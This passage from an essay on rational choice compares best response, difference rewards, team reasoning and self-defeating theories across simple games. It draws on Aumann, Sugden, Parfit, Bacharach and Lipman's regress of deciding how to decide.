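| Difference reward | 2 | 1/4 or 1/3 | 10, 1 or 0.91 | 0 against a best responder |

In the three-player minority game, a player wins only by being alone, so players who all make the same pure choice get nothing. When they split two and one, there is always a winner, and the average payoff is 1/3. This split is also stable, like the split of 50 and 51 in the larger game. But players who all follow the same instructions can't produce it reliably. If each goes left with probability p, each wins with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 1/4, when they all toss coins.

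Best response and the difference reward have the same entries in this game because they give players the same incentives. Suppose the other two players go left with probabilities a and b. By going left instead of right, a player changes both their own chance of winning and the chance that anyone wins by 1 − a − b.

These two rules can also leave both players choosing low in the coordination game, since a player who switched alone would reduce both payoffs to zero. (The figure of 0.91 comes from a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses high only one time in 11.)

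No rule guarantees the best result in all three games. The common mixed choice comes closest, falling short only in the minority game, by 1/12 of a point per player. The difference reward can achieve the best result in every game but is not guaranteed to. Even so, the first three columns use the same standard, average payoff, for every rule. They show that no single rule is enough, which is a weaker conclusion than Boschetti's.

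The last column is better evidence for him, because it reverses the ranking in the swap, where best response does worst when everyone follows it and best when only one player does. A lone best responder also does well in the minority game if the other two have both made the common pure choice, because the side they leave empty wins every round. In the coordination game, if the other player is settled on low, someone who makes the common choice gets nothing, while a best responder gets 1. So a rule can be judged by the average payoff of a group that follows it or by the payoff of one follower given what everyone else does, and these standards can favour different rules.

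### The standard reply

Many game theorists would agree with Stalnaker that one criterion covers all these games, which is to choose the best response to what you believe the others will do. The recommended act changes only because the beliefs and payoffs change. In the swap, no belief about the other player's choice makes honesty the better act. In the minority game, the best response is to take the side you think the others will avoid. In the coordination game, choosing high is the best response if you think the other player has more than a 1 in 11 chance of doing the same. On this view, any difficulty in these games lies in forming the beliefs.

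On this view, mutual cheating is not a paradox. Gold and Sugden (2007), who don't share the view, write in *Theories of Team Agency* that its supporters see it as an unfortunate fact that rational acts can together produce a bad result. This fits Binmore's point that two rational players won't both be honest if cheating is rational.

This answers Boschetti's claim as he states it, because the formula applies to every game he discusses. But the choice it picks depends mostly on the player's beliefs, and beliefs about a rational opponent depend on what is rational.

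### Where the beliefs come from

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players' beliefs must be in equilibrium. Sugden tests the argument on a version of matching pennies. Ann wins 2 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails. If the coins differ, Bob wins 2 when he shows tails and 1 when he shows heads. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/3. But Ann, like Holmes, is then indifferent between her options, so she has no reason to prefer those odds to any others.

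Aumann therefore treats the 1/3 as Bob's belief about Ann. He supposes that each player receives private information that leads them to their choice, and that before it arrives, both players assign the same probabilities to what it might be. Ann knows that she would never make an inferior choice, so she assigns a probability of zero to information that would lead her to one. Bob starts with the same probabilities, so he does too. Each player then expects the other to make only best responses, which is what equilibrium requires.

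Sugden argues that this information can't be a reason, because it has to make Ann choose heads or tails when she is indifferent between them. It must be some kind of psychological impulse, and both players must believe that the impulse to show heads has a probability of exactly 1/3. Aumann would then have derived a belief about a psychological mechanism without using any psychology. Sugden also rejects the assumption that the players start with the same probabilities, because the same evidence may support more than one reasonable belief.

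Without that assumption, almost any choice in this game is defensible. Ann can show heads because she expects Bob to show heads. He might do that because he expects her to show tails, which she might do because she expects him to show tails, and so on. She could defend tails the same way. Each chain of beliefs is consistent, but neither gives Ann a reason to hold it instead of the other.

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on. Sugden argues that this assumption is incoherent in games like matching pennies, because it requires players to have probabilities for each other's choices but may leave them no way to form any. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can use records and a theory of air pressure.

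He finds a similar problem when players take turns. If Ann stops the game at once, neither player gets anything. If she continues, she pays £1 and Bob receives £10. Bob can then stop, or pay £1 so that Ann receives £10. Finally, Ann can stop, or pay another £1 so that Bob receives another £10. She would gain nothing by that last payment, so by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store paradox, she should stop at the start.

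But this conclusion depends on what Bob would do if she continued. He would have just seen her do something that, according to the argument, no rational player does. He might decide that she is irrational, and if he thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance she would make the last payment, he would continue. Ann would then end up with £9. To show that she must stop at the start, the theory has to rule out this estimate, which requires an assumption about how people expect irrational players to behave.

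Sugden's criticism is convincing against a theory in which players know only the rules and that the other players are rational. It is weaker against best response itself, because real players usually know more, often from one another's past behaviour.

### Theories that defeat themselves

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) examined whether a theory can fail by its own standard. His main example is the self-interest theory, according to which each person's ultimate aim should be that their own life go as well as possible. Someone who always succeeds in doing what is best for them can't make their own life worse by those acts, but being the kind of person who always does this can make it worse.

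Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, which Parfit can pay only once he is there. Paying would then be worse for him, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver leaves without him. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

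In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Psychologists who can reliably detect intentions will decide whether you have this one. If you do, you get the money at once and keep it even if you never drink the toxin.

Sugden compares two people who receive this offer. Rachael always chooses whatever will have the best results from that point on. She knows that on Tuesday she will have no reason to drink, so she can't sincerely intend to, and she gets nothing. Irene thinks that having formed an intention is reason enough to carry it out. She forms the intention, gets the million and drinks. By Rachael's own standard, Irene's way of deciding has better results. But Rachael can't adopt it merely for those results, because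 on Tuesday the same concern for results would lead her not to drink.

Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe a different theory, and he denies that this makes the theory false. Under the self-interest theory, the stranded driver should become trustworthy if he can, so following the theory isn't what leaves him in the desert overnight. This defends the theory well as a criterion, but if he had used it as a decision rule, he would still have been left in the desert.

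A theory can also be self-defeating for a group. In the swap, if both players successfully do what is best for themselves, both end up worse off than if neither had. Parfit thinks the self-interest theory still doesn't fail in its own terms, because each player has done the best they could for themselves. People who are honest can reply that *we* do better, but *each* still does worse for themselves than they could have. If people were choosing a code to teach in schools, then under the self-interest theory they should vote for some version of morality. But a theory can apply to everyone without being a code for everyone to follow together.

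This distinction answers much of Boschetti's argument. He expects one definition both to guide individuals and to organise the group well, but the self-interest theory is meant only to do the first. It doesn't follow that the theory is right. Parfit points out that many bad theories don't condemn themselves.

Giving everyone a common aim, as the difference reward does, removes the conflict between each and we. Parfit shows that such a theory can't be self-defeating for the group, because people who achieve the best outcome must all have followed it. But people can also all follow it and reach a poor outcome, as when both players are settled on low. Parfit calls the theory indeterminate in such cases, because it directs people neither towards the best outcome nor away from it.

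### Asking what we should do

The coordination game is awkward for the standard reply because the right answer seems obvious. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone chooses high in experiments with such games. Yet best response recommends high only to a player who already expects the other to choose it, and the same is true for the other player. If both expected low instead, best response would recommend low to each, and both expectations would prove correct.

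One attempted fix, treating the other player's two choices as equally likely, fails. It makes high worth 5 and low worth 0.5, but if the argument were valid, the other player would use it too and choose high for certain, so the even odds would be wrong. Caring about the other player doesn't help either, because both players always get the same amount, and the game stays the same however much weight they give to each other's payoffs.

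A Kantian concern does help. Under Alger and Weibull's formula, a player who gives this concern a weight above 1/10 prefers high, even if certain that the other player will choose low. Van Leeuwen and Alger measured an average weight of about 1/10.

Sugden proposes that the players ask what they should do as partners. Game theorists sometimes imagine an authoritative book of advice on how to play every game. A book on chess addresses each player separately, but a book on bridge can address two partners, and its author can assume that both will follow it. For the coordination game, a book for partners would tell them both to choose high. Asking whether this is rational for one partner alone would lead back into the regress, and Sugden suggests that the question may not need an answer.

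Gold and Sugden set out this team reasoning as an argument that each member can use:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that each of us identifies with the group, meaning that we think of it as a single agent with a single aim.
3. It is common knowledge that each of us wants to achieve that aim.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of acts achieves it best.
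5. So I should do my part in that combination.

If the aim in the swap is the highest total, team reasoning leads both players to be honest. Unlike the symmetry argument, it doesn't depend on the members making the same choice, so it could also assign one member to go left and the others to go right. Gold and Sugden report that 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in one-off, anonymous prisoner's dilemmas played for money. Some of them may be reasoning as a team, but altruism or a dislike of inequality could produce the same behaviour.

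Team reasoning may be the best candidate for a single criterion, because individual reasoning is the special case in which the team has one member. "Do your part in what is best for your team" then covers both the honest player and the cheat. However, this criterion tells players what to do only when one combination of choices is best. The three-player minority game has six best combinations, since any of the three players can be the lone winner, on either side. Unless something singles one out, the team can do no better than have everyone toss a coin, which gives each player an average payoff of 1/4.

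The criterion also gives opposite advice in the swap depending on whether Ann's team is Ann alone or Ann and Bob. The economist Michael Bacharach, who developed one of the main versions of the theory, thought that whether people identify with a group is a matter of psychology and depends on how they frame the problem. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, argued that some tendencies to reason as a team fit findings in social psychology and evolutionary biology. That may explain why people reason this way, but it doesn't show that they ought to. Gold and Colman think that attempts to show that reason requires people to identify with a group face large and probably insurmountable problems, and they look to morality instead. If they are right, rationality alone won't settle the disagreement about the swap, because the answer depends on who counts as "we".

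A player may also be the only one reasoning as a team. Bacharach extended his theory to players who are unsure whether the others are reasoning this way. If the team aims to maximize the players' total, Ann's honesty in the swap adds $1 whatever Bob does, so she should send her object even if she is almost sure that he will cheat and leave her with nothing. Gold and Sugden's argument doesn't lead to this conclusion because it applies only when both players know that they are both reasoning as a team, so it doesn't cover Ann's choice when she is unsure about Bob.

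### Choosing a criterion by a criterion

Choosing among these criteria requires a standard. If the standard is how well a group does when everyone follows the same rule, best response loses in the swap. If it is how well one person does, given what everyone else does, best response can't lose, by definition. Each standard favours the rule built on it, and choosing between the standards would require another one. Boschetti's preferred options have the same problem. He wants definitions that are useful to the agents in terms of performance and organisation, but usefulness is itself a criterion, and he would apply it in every game.

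Economists have described a similar regress in choosing how to decide. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that, under expected utility theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Choosing the method of deciding that gives the best results after its costs may not help, because a person who finds it hard to choose the best act may also find it hard to choose the best method, or the best method of choosing a method.

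Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent who can take $100 or a payment that depends on a complicated calculation. Suppose the payment is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise, and the agent considers these equally likely. If the agent does the calculation before choosing, the choice is worth $150 on average, minus the cost of the calculation. If that cost is equally likely to be $10 or $80, doing the calculation first is worth $105 on average, which is better than taking the $100.

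Now suppose the agent can buy a $2 manual that gives the correct cost of the calculation. The agent could then do the calculation only if it was cheap, and take the $100 otherwise. Buying the manual is worth half of $140 plus half of $100, minus $2, or $118. But the agent may also be unsure whether the manual is reliable, and could pay someone to check it.

Lipman starts with the available acts and adds every procedure that could reduce the agent's uncertainty about them. These procedures bring new uncertainty, such as how much effort they will take, so he adds procedures for reducing that too, and so on. He looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way of investigating those options.

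Repeating this step through every finite level isn't generally enough. A procedure might investigate something at the first level, then something at the second, and so on without limit. Such a procedure belongs to no finite level and becomes available only when we consider all the levels together, so Lipman adds further levels beyond the finite ones. He proves that the process reaches a fixed point if it continues long enough. The proof requires a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Without that limit, by Cantor's diagonal argument, there would always be more possible calculations than the agent's uncertainty could cover.

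The agent doesn't have to think through all these levels. They are the theorist's way of describing everything the agent could do, including thinking more. At the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option seems best, even if that impression is badly mistaken. A theorist can therefore consistently describe people with limited abilities as choosing the best available way to decide.

This resolves the regress of methods but not the regress of criteria, because Lipman assumes that agents choose what they perceive to be best for themselves. He argues that theorists have no alternative, because only pure whim would explain why someone who saw one option as best took another, and theorists can't predict whim. A team reasoner could accept the construction and still object to the words "for themselves".
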